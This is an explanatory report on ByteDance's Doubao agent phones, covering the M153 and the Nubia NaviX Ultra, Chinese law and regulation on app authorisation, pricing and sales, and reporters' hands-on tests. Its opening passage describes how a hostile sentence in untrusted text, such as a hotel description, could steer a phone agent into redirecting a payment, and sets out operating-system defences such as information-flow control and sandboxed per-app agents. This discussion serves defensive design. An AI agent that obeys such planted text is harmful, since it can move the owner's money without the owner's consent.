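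Many researchers no longer rely on the model to resist hostile instructions. *AOHP* (2026), which presents an open-source version of Android rebuilt for agents, argues that the operating system should control what data an agent sees and what it may do with that data. One technique is information-flow control, in which the system labels everything that comes from an untrusted source, such as the hotel's description, and anything the agent derives from it. A fixed rule then prevents labelled material from being used to determine, for instance, who receives a payment. The hostile sentence may still mislead the model, but the system blocks the harmful action.

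Zou and colleagues propose something similar in a design called Aura. A central agent deals with the user, a separate sandboxed agent handles each app, and a kernel checks the permissions between them. Such designs make the agent less convenient, because owners often want untrusted text to influence it, as when it reads reviews to choose a restaurant. A rule strict enough to stop every attack would also block some of these uses.

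### Whose permission the agent needs

Suppose the data were safe and nobody could fool the agent. The app companies would still object that ByteDance hadn't asked them.

Some Chinese lawyers would apply a rule they call double authorisation to the Doubao agent. Under this rule, a company that uses a customer's login or consent to obtain data held by a platform must first get permission from both the customer and the platform. A law professor at Wuhan University explains and argues against the rule in *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算* (2026).

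The rule comes from court judgments based on the general clause of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, because no statute dealt with the question at the time. In the best-known case, the social network Sina Weibo sued Maimai, a career-networking app that had collected information about Weibo's users. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court held in 2016 that an app taking user data through a platform's open interface needed the platform's authorisation as well as the users' consent. But Maimai was building its own product out of other people's data, including data on people who had never signed up for it, whereas an owner who has an agent book a flight is doing personal business in a personal account.

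The professor's counter-argument rests on that difference. A user may lawfully open a travel app and press the button for a window seat on a flight from Beijing to Hangzhou. Under double authorisation, the same press becomes unlawful if the user has an agent do it without the travel company's agreement. The professor finds this absurd, and adds that an agent's maker could never collect permissions from thousands of apps in advance. Many of those apps belong to its competitors, who would decide whether it could enter the market.

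The professor also argues that legislation has superseded the courts' rule. China's data laws, from a 2012 decision of the legislature to the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, require consent from the person the information concerns, but never from the company storing it. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law, as amended in 2025, now prohibits obtaining other businesses' data by fraud, by coercion, or by evading or breaking technical protections. The law therefore restricts how a company obtains data but doesn't require it to get the other business's permission first.

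This last point helps ByteDance less than it seems to. An app's checks for automated use are arguably a technical protection, and an agent that taps like a person may count as evading them, whether or not its maker intended that. A court could accept the professor's whole argument about consent and still rule against ByteDance if its agent kept operating an app despite measures to block it.

Two foreign cases partly support the professor's view. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company whose browser includes an agent that can shop in the user's Amazon account, and won a preliminary injunction. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted the injunction, reasoning that in such a case it is the user who accesses Amazon. In Europe, Meta barred other companies' general AI assistants from WhatsApp's business interface and later offered to admit them for a fee. The European Commission concluded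 that the fee amounted to a ban, and in June 2026 ordered Meta to restore access on the old terms. Both decisions are provisional, and neither binds a Chinese court. The WhatsApp case also depended on market power, so its reasoning would help an agent challenge WeChat far more than it would help one challenge a small app.

The professor would limit an agent to the task the user has approved. Permission to buy a train ticket would cover searching, choosing a seat and paying, but not reading the user's chats. Users should be able to interrupt the agent and inspect a log of what it did. Platforms could still block suspicious logins and floods of requests, but couldn't exclude an agent merely because it is automated.

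The professor is less convincing when comparing an agent that "watches" an advert for its owner to a person who starts the advert and goes to get a glass of water. People leave the room only sometimes, whereas an advertiser who pays for an agent's attention gets nothing every time, because an advert never leads an agent to buy anything. The argument from delegation is strongest when the user wants a result, such as a seat on a plane. It is weak for adverts, reward schemes and competitive games.

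The China Software Industry Association issued *智能体行为安全要求* (2025), a standard on the safe behaviour of agents, on 10 October 2025, before the M153 existed. Under the standard, other companies' apps should not demand extra authorisation in a way that interferes with the user's control. Universities, smaller software firms and regional associations drafted it. The standard is voluntary, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are not listed as drafters, so it shows that double authorisation was contested but did not settle the matter.

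The consultancy Frost & Sullivan takes the opposite view in *侵入式Agent产业治理白皮书* (2026). It calls agents that bypass an app's official interfaces "invasive" and blames them for privacy leaks, financial losses and confusion over responsibility. The last complaint is the hardest to answer, because even a user entitled to delegate a purchase may not know who is responsible when it goes wrong.

### Who pays for a wrong order

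If the owner asks for one carton of milk and ten arrive, the owner may have spoken unclearly, or ByteDance's model may have misread the quantity. The phone may also have tapped the wrong spot, or the shopping app may have preselected a multipack.

As far as the shop is concerned, the Wuhan professor would treat the order as the owner's. Under China's Civil Code, what an agent does in someone's name and within its authority binds that person. The professor applies this rule to software only by analogy, because software has no legal personality. The analogy works well for the order the owner wanted. An order for ten cartons exceeds the authority the owner gave, but the shop received a normal order from a logged-in account and could not know what the owner had told the phone. The professor accepts that the scope of an authorisation can be hard to establish once there is a dispute.

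The owner could try to recover the cost of a wrong purchase from ByteDance or ZTE, but Liu Huiyong, whom the news site Huanqiu quoted in April 2025, expected users to have difficulty getting redress. Data passes between the phone's maker, the agent's developer and a cloud provider, so a leak is hard to trace to any one of them. A wrong purchase raises the same problem.

To find out what happened to the milk, someone would need the owner's words, the screen at each step, the model's reasoning and the position of each tap. ByteDance promises to delete the uploaded screenshots when the task ends, which is good for privacy but destroys some of the best evidence. A log on the phone would be a reasonable compromise, and the software association's standard requires agents to record instructions and actions so that users can review them. Even then, an owner making a claim against ByteDance would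 depend on a record written by ByteDance's own software.

A simpler safeguard is for the agent to stop before any money moves. In December 2025 ByteDance left payment to the owner. The association's standard goes further. Under it, agents are to avoid making payments, transferring money, trading shares, changing passwords, signing agreements and unlocking doors. They may place orders without paying, provided the user is notified and can stop them at any time. Chen Tianhao, a professor at Tsinghua University, has recommended standards, possibly mandatory ones, that would require an agent to hand back control when it reaches a high-risk step.

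An owner who approves a basket with ten cartons in it has had a chance to notice the quantity, so confirmation moves much of the loss onto the owner. That seems fair when the page is clear and confirmations are rare, but less fair if the owner has to approve something every few minutes. Wang Yuan, a data-law scholar whom Sacks cites, warns that people stop paying attention to consent boxes when there are too many. Owners can instead agree once, in advance, as users of the Caocao ride service do when they turn on password-free payment, but the association's standard lists password-free payment among the things an agent shouldn't do.

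In the report that 华龙网 carried in October 2026, CCTV said it was undecided who would be responsible if malicious software infected an authorised agent or the agent leaked private data. In *正在形成的一套agent行动许可系统* (2026), on the business site Huxiu, the commentator 王零壹 wrote that China had begun to build systems for identifying and authorising agents, but that the part dealing with responsibility was the least mature.

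### The state's response

Chinese officials seem to have deliberately waited to act. Industry contacts told Sacks, who visited Beijing just after the M153's release, that regulators were watching how the phone was used before deciding how to intervene.

Their first major document came on 8 May 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration issued *Implementation Opinions* on agents together with the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning body. The newsletter Sinocism published the text in Chinese and English. The Opinions treat safety and controllability as a minimum condition for developing agents. They call for tools that can detect, intervene in, block and recover from non-compliant behaviour by agents. The central rule on permissions, 王零壹 reports, is that an agent may not do more than the user has authorised. The three bodies also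 want to explore a registration platform for agents, digital identities and "behaviour fences" that confine what an agent can do.

The rule on authorisation limits what an agent may do. An agent that reads the owner's chats while buying a train ticket would break it. But the rule doesn't establish that the owner's authorisation is enough to enter someone else's app, so both sides of the argument over double authorisation could accept it.

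The Opinions are a policy document, not a law, and Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls them guidelines. Much of the language is soft. The three bodies "encourage" companies to follow the relevant standards, and they support mandatory standards in fields such as healthcare, transport, media and public security. A company whose agent exceeded its authority would probably face more legal risk under the Personal Information Protection Law. AI legislation was still in preparation, and the State Council's plan for 2026 called for faster work on it, according to the policy briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

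In June the government published seven national standards on how agents connect with one another and with tools, covering matters such as identity codes, descriptions of agents' abilities and how agents find each other. 祝嫣然 (2026), in *智能体互联网从概念走向落地*, explains that verified identity is meant to make agents' actions traceable. This could help banks recognise an authorised agent, but only if the phone passed the agent's identity on to them. The standards are guidance documents, so companies are free to ignore them. Standards for auditing agents and for transactions, which would matter most for the ten cartons of milk, were still to come in July, as Xinhua reported in *工业和信息化部：依托标准牵引智能体技术创新* (2026).

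A stronger rule followed on 6 November 2026, after both Doubao phones had gone on sale. In China a phone needs a licence to connect to the public network, and the industry ministry used this requirement to regulate phones with preinstalled agents. *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026), from the business news site 每经网, gives the main provisions. Such phones must pass tests of how the agent works with the device, and their makers must assess the risk of fraud. If a phone changes significantly after receiving its licence, the maker must report the change and resubmit the phone for testing. These duties apply more directly to ZTE than to ByteDance because the manufacturer needs the licence.

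The ministry's notice also affects phones that people already own. According to Xinhua, a company must draw up a plan, have experts assess it and ask for comments before upgrading the agent on those phones. This could slow down a product like the M153, which ByteDance and ZTE had promised to update every two weeks.

The notice leans towards the view that an agent needs the app company's permission. It calls for getting developers to declare whether they agree to let agents call on their apps, and such declarations would have little point if a refusal had no effect. But the notice only encourages declarations, and doesn't rule that an agent must stay out of every app whose developer hasn't answered.

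Later in November, twenty organisations launched a voluntary code of conduct on agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, covering trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them, as 人民网 reported in *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026). They included ByteDance's Douyin, as well as Tencent, Alibaba and Ant, whose apps had blocked the M153 a year earlier.

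## September 2026: what ByteDance and Nubia put on sale

By January 2026, a few weeks after apps blocked the M153, ByteDance was planning a successor. Unnamed sources told TechNode that the phone would come out in the mid-to-late second quarter. It went on sale on 16 September, eleven weeks after that quarter ended.

### Rumours, approvals and a late launch

ZTE's Nubia brand, the partner the January sources had named, again made the hardware, and ByteDance supplied the AI. The sources also said that several internet companies, including ride-hailing, food delivery and ticketing platforms, had given ByteDance partial access. In April, TechNode relayed claims by technology bloggers that ByteDance had reached partial agreements with platforms linked to Alibaba. The bloggers also said that two of China's five largest phone makers had begun talks with the Doubao team.

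Only part of this had visibly come true by the launch. 智东西's *5999元，努比亚“二代豆包手机”首发深度体验，Agent Phone成了？* (2026) lists three services the assistant could call through MCP in September: the ride company Caocao, a map service and ByteDance's own music app, Qishui Music. None of them was a food delivery or ticketing service. The Alibaba rumour is harder to judge. The agent couldn't operate Alibaba's shopping app Taobao, but Alibaba also owns the navigation app Amap, and 智东西 doesn't name the company behind the map service. An agreement could also have fallen through, or covered functions that weren't ready.

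The need for approval probably caused some of the delay. On 15 July the Cyberspace Administration published its first list of registered generative AI services for phones. The seven entries included Nubia's Doubao model, Apple Intelligence and the models of Huawei and Xiaomi, according to 虎嗅网's *5999元买AI智能体，二代豆包手机值不值？* (2026). A second-quarter launch would have preceded the list. Registration gives the companies a basis for offering the model to the public, but 虎嗅网 cautions that it doesn't cover every system-level function.

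Ni Fei, the head of ZTE's phone business, announced the same day that Nubia had led the way in registering a model for an agent, as 凤凰网科技 reported in *努比亚AI智能体手机NaviX Ultra官宣，内置豆包手机助手* (2026). Three much larger companies were on the same list, so his claim is true only if their models don't count as agents.

Nubia announced the NaviX Ultra on 16 July and showed it at the World AI Conference, where it won an award. In an interview that IT之家 summarised in *全球首款AI智能体手机努比亚NaviX Ultra亮相WAIC，搭载豆包手机助手* (2026), Ni said the partnership was about to complete a full cycle of technical validation and product iteration. In July the companies were preparing about 200,000 phones, according to 钛媒体, compared with about 30,000 for the M153.

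The phone received its network licence on 1 September, according to TechNode's *Nubia's Doubao-powered AI agent phone clears network access approval* (2026). *“豆包手机”量产机型，9月上市！* (王, 2026) describes the phone as a mass-production model, unlike the M153. The licence came two months before the industry ministry tightened its rules for phones with preinstalled agents, though those rules also cover later upgrades.

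### What phone makers would pay

According to TechNode, the January sources also said ByteDance planned to charge phone makers a fee to license the technology and a subscription for the AI services. The sources gave no amounts, and neither company seems to have confirmed the arrangement.

A subscription would at least suit ByteDance's costs, which rise with every screenshot a model processes. If an owner gave the agent ten tasks a day, each of ten steps, a model would have to process screenshots for about 36,500 steps a year. If ByteDance charged only once, when the phone was sold, it would lose more money on a customer the more that customer used the agent.

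Large phone makers have less reason to like this model. Google has long paid Apple to be the default search engine on the iPhone because that position brings in users. ByteDance would ask for an even better position and charge the phone maker for it. Nubia might accept that because it needed something to set its phones apart. Companies like Xiaomi and Oppo, which have their own assistants and many more customers, could reasonably expect ByteDance to pay them.

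### Calling the assistant

ByteDance released the consumer version on 14 September. According to 智东西's *豆包手机助手正式版突然官宣，跨App办事能力暴涨，努比亚新机首发* (2026), the company stressed reliability and everyday use over new abilities and promised the update to owners of the M153.

The most visible change from the M153 is an orange button on the side of the NaviX Ultra with a built-in fingerprint reader, which M153 owners can't get through an update. One press wakes the assistant and checks the owner's fingerprint, so there is no need to unlock the phone separately. Ni said the button's nickname was 牛马键, the "ox and horse key", after a Chinese slang term for overworked employees.

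If someone else presses the button while the phone is locked, the assistant refuses some sensitive requests, such as looking up a contact's number. The owner can choose how it responds to people it hasn't verified. This helps protect against a colleague or thief who picks up the phone, but it does little about the banks' problem with the M153, because a bank's server receives no information about who pressed the button.

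The owner can also call the assistant by saying "Doubao Doubao", by speaking quietly into the phone at close range, or by touching one of Nubia's earbuds. It understands more than ten Chinese dialects, including Cantonese, Hokkien, Hakka and Shanghainese, according to DoNews' *全球首款AI智能体手机正式上市！努比亚NaviX Ultra 5499元起*. The speech model is full-duplex, meaning it keeps listening while it talks, so the owner can interrupt it. In a continuous mode, the assistant stays active and takes several instructions in a row. 智东西 found that it sometimes acted before the speaker had finished.

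Nubia says its phone's wake-up rate in noisy places was 48% better than that of competing products. If 48% is a relative improvement, the competing products can't have woken more than about 68% of the time, since 1.48 × 68% is about 100%. That would mean Nubia either chose a very difficult test or compared its phone with products that often failed to wake in noise.

### What the assistant can see and remember

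The assistant can answer questions about whatever is on the screen without the owner taking a screenshot or switching apps. The M153 could do some of this too. The consumer version can also start a task from what is on the screen. In one of ByteDance's demonstrations, a user points the camera at a room and asks for a cabinet that suits the decor, is at most 1.2 metres wide and costs at most 1,000 yuan. The assistant finds three. In another, it reads a photographed school timetable and adds the lessons to the user's calendar.

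At the launch, Ni also showed a blind man holding up the phone while Doubao described the view in front of him. 钛媒体 points out that the ordinary Doubao app could already describe images. The assistant removes the steps of finding the app, opening it and choosing the right function, which matters a lot to someone who can't see the screen.

With permission, the assistant also searches the photos, text messages and notes stored on the phone. To add to this material, the owner can save the current screen to a local memory by saying "remember this", swiping up with three fingers, or pressing the AI key and a volume key together. The assistant can also automatically save items the owner bookmarks.

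The assistant can also draw on recordings. The owner can say "record this for me" without unlocking the phone, and the assistant transcribes the recording with Feishu's service. It separates the speakers, translates, and summarises the main points. The owner can later ask, for example, which product suggestions came up in yesterday's interview, and get an answer from the transcript. The assistant can also summarise phone calls, unless the owner turns this off.

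These functions are more modest than operating another company's app, but they use the phone's own data and ByteDance's own services, so Tencent and Alibaba have much less opportunity to block them. The same is true of call answering, where the owner sets rules for categories of caller, such as couriers, and the assistant answers with a prepared reply. The dispute over apps may not matter much to people who buy the phone mainly for this kind of help.

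### Tasks that run while the owner does something else

The consumer version runs tasks in the background so that the owner can keep using the phone while the agent spends several minutes comparing prices, for example. The owner can check progress on the lock screen, queue several tasks, move an urgent one to the front or add a condition to a task that has already started. If the owner takes over the screen, the agent pauses and continues afterwards.

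The owner can also save a complicated request under a short command, or have the assistant start a task automatically at a certain time or place, or after a certain event. ByteDance's examples are a summary of AI news posted to a Feishu group at 11 every morning, and an air conditioner that comes on when the owner gets home. The owner gives permission for automatic tasks when setting the rule, and may not be looking when the agent acts. That's harmless with an air conditioner, but a mistake in a message to a group of colleagues could go out before anyone notices.

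ByteDance and Nubia say the agent can carry out tasks of several hundred steps lasting tens of minutes. This is a very ambitious claim. Suppose an agent never recovers from a mistake and has to complete a 200-step task four times out of five, roughly the success rate that Nubia gives for the phone overall. It would need to get each step right with probability

$$0.8^{1/200} \approx 0.999$$

or about 99.9% of the time. An agent at 98% per step would finish such a task less than 2% of the time. So if the claim is true, the agent must be good at noticing its mistakes and correcting them.

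Zhao Ganlin, who leads product experience for the assistant, said its four main abilities are planning complicated tasks, handling unfamiliar apps, keeping track of earlier results during very long tasks, and correcting itself. When the agent meets an obstacle, it is supposed to look for another way and explain the options to the owner instead of reporting an error or making the decision itself.

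### How it chooses between an interface and a tap

The M153 had a basic mode for tapping on the screen and a separate "Pro" mode for calling system tools. The consumer version has only one mode, and the model chooses which method to use. It divides the request into smaller tasks, works out which depend on others, and then checks what the phone and its apps offer for each.

| Part of a task | Method | What it requires |
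|---|---|---|
| Set an alarm, check the calendar, find a contact, change a setting | System interface | Access from the phone's maker |
| Send a Feishu message or book a meeting | Feishu's interface | ByteDance's own service |
| Order a Caocao car, look up a route, play a song | MCP | A company that has connected its service |
| Do something in an app that offers no interface | Simulated taps | An app that the agent may operate |

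One request can combine several of these. In ByteDance's demonstration, a user asks for a car to the address on the screen, with a stop on the way. Once in the car, the user asks the assistant to send the licence plate to a colleague on Feishu, with a message to come down in ten minutes. The assistant could read the address from the screen, order the car from Caocao through MCP and send the message through Feishu's interface, without simulating any taps. If the colleague used WeChat, sending the message would require simulated taps or an agreement with Tencent.

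According to 钛媒体, the agent uses simulated taps for services that have no direct interface but allow automation. 智东西 found that only three services had connected through MCP, so in practice the agent still carried out most phone operations with simulated taps. ByteDance kept this function in beta, saying that GUI agents were still developing quickly.

Automatic selection is easier for the owner, who shouldn't have to know what an interface is. If the assistant orders through MCP, Caocao can recognise that the request came from Doubao, but if the agent taps through another ride company's app, that company receives what looks like an ordinary customer's order. Without a record, the owner may not know which method was used, which matters when something goes wrong.

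At the launch, the agent could simulate taps in only a small group of apps. Nubia said it supported ByteDance's apps, ZTE's system functions and third-party tools that had signed up, according to 快科技's *豆包手机NaviX Ultra实测* (2026). Taobao, JD.com and Pinduoduo were excluded because, during a 30-day notice period, ByteDance kept the agent out of any app that hadn't agreed to SAEP, its new permission protocol. Testers could still use the agent in JD.com and Baidu Maps before the launch event, but by the event 智东西 saw both marked as unsupported and only some ByteDance and ZTE apps still available.

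In December 2025, ByteDance demonstrated the unfinished M153 in eight apps, six of them made by other companies. The finished phone cost much more, but on its first day the agent apparently could not operate any of those six.

### The safeguards

ByteDance says the assistant collects only "reasonable and necessary" data and leaves control with the user. The company also sorts the agent's possible actions into levels and manages each level differently, according to 券商中国's *“豆包手机”来了！有哪些不一样？* (2026). The article refers users to a full security white paper on Doubao's website.

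The assistant may require the owner's fingerprint before looking up a contact on a locked phone. It searches photos and messages only with permission. It can find a product and provide a link, but the owner has to confirm and pay by hand. The M153 already prompted users for a second confirmation before risky actions, so the consumer version seems to have extended an existing system.

There is also more outside evidence about privacy than there was for the M153. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, tested how the assistant protects data moving between the phone and the cloud. It gave the assistant L5, the highest of five levels, as IT之家 reported in *豆包手机助手通过泰尔实验室首批端云协同机密计算能力评测* (2026). The test's 15 parts covered encryption, key management, tamper-resistant hardware and remote attestation, which lets the phone check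 what code a server is running.

The assistant uses confidential computing. Normally a cloud server decrypts data before working on it, so someone who controls the server could read it. With confidential computing, the server decrypts the data only inside a protected part of the hardware that other software on the machine can't read.

The first owners of the M153 had to trust ByteDance's promise to delete their screenshots. A well-designed confidential system is a real improvement because it gives ByteDance's staff far less opportunity to see users' screenshots. But the test covered the path between phone and cloud. It doesn't show that the agent can resist prompt injection, or that a bank balance mentioned in a conversation won't appear on the owner's other devices.

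The test also casts doubt on IT之家's July report that all of the core model's computing ran on the phone and user data didn't have to go to the cloud. ByteDance would have little reason to have a protected cloud environment tested if the assistant never used one. IT之家 may have confused the small models on the phone with the whole assistant, especially since the regulator's list was for AI that runs on phones. By September, at least, ByteDance was presenting the cloud as a normal part of the system.

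虎嗅网's *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, objects that none of this removes INJECT_EVENTS, the system-level permission that the M153 used to produce taps. It compares the permission to a butler's master key. The comparison is fair up to a point, because Android would still let the assistant tap in any app. The limits on where it taps come from ByteDance's own software and rules, which an update could change. But the critic's main complaint is that ByteDance should have used service interfaces instead.

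### The phone and its price

The NaviX Ultra started at 5,999 yuan, or 5,499 yuan after a government subsidy, with 12 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage. A version with 16 GB and 512 GB cost 6,499 yuan, and one with 16 GB and 1 TB cost 7,499 yuan, according to 凤凰网科技's *努比亚NaviX Ultra发布* (2026). The 6,499-yuan version cost 3,000 yuan, or 86%, more than the M153, which had the same amounts of memory and storage.

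Buyers got a better phone for that money, with Qualcomm's fifth-generation Snapdragon 8 Elite chip, a 200-megapixel main camera and a 6.78-inch screen. To support the agent, Nubia fitted a large 7,100 mAh battery, more cooling and stronger antennas, because a task that runs for half an hour uses a lot of power and fails if the connection drops. Its software divides the processor's capacity between the app the owner is using and the agent's background work.

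It is unclear how much of the price, if any, pays for Doubao. At 5,999 yuan, the phone was among the expensive Android models, where buyers compare it with established brands. 虎嗅网 doubted that Nubia could compete there once the initial excitement faded. Nubia has a weak reputation for premium phones, and it was selling this one only online, so people couldn't try the agent in a shop. The market was also shrinking, and most people could get much of what Doubao offers by installing the free app on their existing phones.

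### Reservations and sales

By 10:30 on 15 September, customers had reserved 369,000 phones on the shopping platform JD.com, as 每日经济新闻 reported in *“豆包手机”努比亚NaviX Ultra预约量突破36万人* (2026). Three hours later the number was 373,000. This is nearly twice the 200,000 phones that the companies had planned in July to supply, but a reservation only expresses interest, and many people who make one never buy. A little over half of the people who reserved a phone would have had to buy one for the supply to sell out.

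On the evening of 16 September, Nubia announced that sales had passed 100 million yuan in one second, a claim that DoNews repeated in *努比亚：NaviX UItra手机现货开售，销售额一秒破亿*. The number of phones behind it is easy to estimate:

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{5{,}999} \approx 16{,}700$$

The claim amounts to about 13,300 phones if everyone bought the most expensive version, or about 18,200 if everyone bought the cheapest and Nubia counted the price after subsidy. Both figures are less than a tenth of the planned supply.

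That is plausible for a phone with hundreds of thousands of reservations, since many buyers were presumably waiting to order at the same moment. However, Nubia didn't give the number of phones, and it is unclear from the announcement whether unpaid orders counted. The one-second figure also doesn't show how sales went over the following hour. For comparison, the entire first batch of the M153, about 30,000 phones at 3,499 yuan, was worth 105 million yuan and took up to a day to sell.

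Nubia doesn't seem to have published a sales total since then. On 10 November it opened orders for a special edition with an embossed back inspired by Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, which went on sale six days later for 6,999 yuan, according to 快科技's *第二代豆包手机！努比亚NaviX Ultra星空典藏版预售 6999元* (2026). That was 500 yuan more than the standard version with the same 16 GB of memory and 512 GB of storage. The edition shows that Nubia was still investing in the phone two months after the launch, but not that it was selling well, because phone makers also use special editions to revive interest when sales slow down.

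Even if Nubia sold all 200,000 phones, they would make up about 0.07% of the 278 million Chinese smartphone shipments that the research firm IDC expected in 2026. ByteDance needs bigger partners to reach a large part of Doubao's hundreds of millions of users with a system-level assistant.

There is little sign that ByteDance had found another phone maker to work with by the launch. It described the NaviX Ultra as the first phone to carry the consumer version, which suggests that it expected others, but the announcement named only Nubia. The two large makers that the bloggers mentioned in April could have been in talks without signing anything. Huawei, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Honor were expected to release new flagship phones later in September.

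Those companies also had some reason to wait. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry observer whom Ma Tong (2026) interviewed for *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus*, thought that the assistant improved the existing smartphone but wasn't enough to reshape the industry, and that its potential would depend on deeper integration with apps. A large phone maker could let Nubia find out whether the app companies would agree to such integration, then decide whether Doubao was worth paying for.

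## What the phone did in its first tests

At the launch, Nubia said the NaviX Ultra successfully carried out its owner's instructions more than 80% of the time. Reporters who tried the phone in September watched it plan a whole business trip, but couldn't get it to order a meal from any of China's three big delivery services. Nubia's figure probably covers only apps the agent was allowed to operate, so both results can be true.

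### The 80% claim

智东西 gives the figure with a list of the apps the agent was allowed to operate. Nubia doesn't seem to have published the tasks and apps it used in the test, the number of attempts or its definition of success, each of which could change the result a great deal.

If half the tasks were as simple as setting an alarm and the agent never failed at those, it would need to complete only 60% of the harder half to reach 80% overall. A success rate is also less certain when it is based on few attempts. An agent that succeeds 16 times out of 20 has an observed success rate of 80%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 58% and 92%. With 400 successes in 500 attempts, the range narrows to between 76% and 83%.

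The length of the tasks matters most. If the agent has to get every one of *n* steps right, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then an 80% success rate requires a success rate per step of

$$p = 0.8^{1/n}$$

For a 20-step task, *p* is 98.9%. For a 100-step task, it is 99.8%, so the agent can get only about one step in 450 wrong. Nubia also advertised tasks of several hundred steps, but it didn't say that the 80% applied to them.

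Real agents don't fit this formula exactly, because they can notice and correct mistakes. An agent that gets 2% of its steps wrong could still finish a 100-step task 80% of the time if it corrected about 89% of its mistakes. So an 80% success rate is believable for short tasks in familiar apps, and would be remarkable for very long ones.

ByteDance was more cautious than its partner, acknowledging when it released the consumer version on 14 September that task stability still needed work, 智东西 reported. A favourable review by 快科技 repeats the claim that the agent can complete more than a hundred steps across several apps without losing track of the task, but doesn't describe a task of that length. None of the published tests counts the agent's steps or reports how often it succeeded in repeated attempts at the same task, so they can't confirm or refute the 80% figure, though they show how the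 agent handled ordinary requests.

### Requests on the day of the launch

The most systematic of these tests was the one Lü ran for Yicai on 16 September, the day the phone went on sale.

| Request | What the assistant did |
|---|---|
| Order a hot latte | Could not use Taobao's delivery service or JD.com; offered Douyin instead, chose a Luckin branch there and left the payment to the user |
| Find the cheapest offer for a product | Compared prices, but would not order in a shopping app that had not agreed |
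| Book a car | Planned the trip and ordered through Caocao |
| Plan a good-value trip for the October holiday | Produced three plans with routes, ticket prices and places to stay |
| Book the tickets for a trip | Declined, and listed the best tickets for the user to look up in a ticketing app |
| Reply to a message in WeChat | Declined, and warned that WeChat might ban the account |
| Find a restaurant rated above 4.8 for under 100 yuan a head | Completed inside Doubao |
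| Set an alarm for 7 o'clock | Completed inside Doubao |

The assistant did best on tasks that didn't need another company's app. The latte order was a less clear success. The assistant placed it only after 吕 gave it permission to use Douyin, which belongs to ByteDance. Luckin's own app had restricted the first Doubao phone in December 2025, but the assistant could order Luckin coffee through Douyin.

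The price comparison ended in a similar way. When the best offer was in an app that hadn't accepted the agent, 吕 could either place the order there by hand or let Doubao buy the product on Douyin. In both cases, the easier choice sent the sale to ByteDance. The agent had few other shops it could use, so this doesn't prove that ByteDance designed it to favour Douyin. Still, a shopping company risks losing orders to ByteDance if it refuses the agent, and accepting it gives ByteDance a part in the company's sales.

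A reporter for *每日经济新闻*, a Chinese business daily, tried the phone on the same day, asking the assistant to publish posts, order takeaway food and shop in WeChat, Xiaohongshu, Meituan and Taobao. The assistant couldn't automate anything in any of these apps. *“豆包手机二代”落地* (2026) attributes this to SAEP, ByteDance's permission protocol.

### Why an earlier test went better

智东西 published its own test less than 20 minutes after Yicai, and in it the assistant did much better. After drawing up a travel plan, it looked up and booked train tickets in 12306, the national railway's app, and booked a hotel through the travel agency Ctrip. The reporter only had to step in to pay.

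Timing partly explains the difference. 智东西 used the phone before the launch event, when the agent could still operate JD.com and several other outside apps, including a Tencent stock-market app. ByteDance seems to have switched off this access by the time of the event because of the notice period, which had begun two days earlier. That accounts for the refusal 吕 met in JD.com, since the same agent on the same model of phone could use the app shortly before.

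The notice period is a weaker explanation for the tickets. It would have been enough to keep the agent out of 12306, which belongs to neither ByteDance nor ZTE, but the assistant gave 吕 a different reason, that a booking involves the traveller's real name, identity card and payment password. Language models' explanations of why they can't do something aren't always accurate, so the notice period may still have been the real cause. ByteDance may also have added a rule about identity data between the two tests. Or the two reporters may have meant different things by "booking", since an agent can choose a train and fill in most of an order without handling a password.

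The tests with Ctrip make a general ban on travel bookings unlikely. *体验完最新的“豆包手机”，我只能说有些可惜* (2026), published by the technology outlet 差评 on 18 September, lists Ctrip and Caocao among the few outside apps that the agent operated fairly reliably. *二代豆包手机，还没解决旧问题* (2026), the columnist 楷楷's review of the tests that had appeared by 8 October, also reports that the phone could book flights and hotels across apps.

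Neither article gives the exact dates of its tests, but 差评 may have begun testing before the apps were switched off. Its article describes the agent comparing products in JD.com and putting them in the basket, then lists JD.com among the apps that the agent couldn't use at all. Both statements could be accurate if the testers used JD.com before the launch event and again afterwards. If Ctrip still worked after the event, it was an exception among the outside apps that ByteDance had demonstrated on the first phone.

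WeChat differs from the other cases because ByteDance had withdrawn the agent from it nine months before the notice period began. The warning about a banned account refers to the risk control that had logged out owners of the first phone.

### The tasks that worked

差评 gave the agent the most demanding task that any of these testers describes in detail. Before starting, the tester wrote a document in Feishu with the dates of a business trip, the city and the places to visit. The agent then did the following:

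1. It read the document and the tester's messages with colleagues in Feishu, and worked out the date of departure and the destinations.
2. It arranged these into a timeline.
3. It opened Ctrip and narrowed down flights by departure time, arrival time and price, then looked for suitable hotels.
4. It stopped to ask whether the tester preferred the metro or a taxi from the airport, and a cheaper hotel or a closer one.
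5. It looked up the distances and travel times between the airport, the hotel and the venue, and put everything into a summary.

All of this ran in the background while the tester used the phone for other things. The test is good evidence that the agent can carry information from one app to another and ask a sensible question when the instructions leave something open. But the tester had made the task easier by putting the important facts in one tidy document in a ByteDance app. Someone whose plans were scattered across WeChat messages would have had to copy them out first.

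The agent could also like and comment on videos in Douyin and save a selection of them. ByteDance can permit this in its own app, but other platforms want people to do these things and try to block software from doing them. 楷楷 reports that the agent failed when users asked it to like posts in Xiaohongshu and WeChat's Moments.

Caocao, a ride-hailing company, was the clearest example of an outside service that worked. Besides 吕, a video reviewer cited by 楷楷 had the phone confirm an address and order a car from a single spoken sentence. The service was in beta, and according to 快科技 it covered only Beijing and Hangzhou at first. Elsewhere in China, buyers of the 5,999-yuan phone could not initially order a ride through Doubao unless another ride company's app permitted simulated taps.

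### Who paid

In every test where the agent reached a payment page by tapping through an app, it stopped there. 吕 paid for the coffee in Douyin by hand, and 智东西's reporter paid for the travel bookings. 差评 found that the agent also stopped for logins and for any information it couldn't confirm.

Three separate testers saw the agent stop at the payment page, as ByteDance had promised. But a handful of payments can't rule out a rare fault. If the agent failed to stop at one payment page in 100, a reporter who tried five purchases would have a 95% chance of seeing no failure. With 200,000 phones making one purchase a week each, the same fault would cause 2,000 unapproved payments every week.

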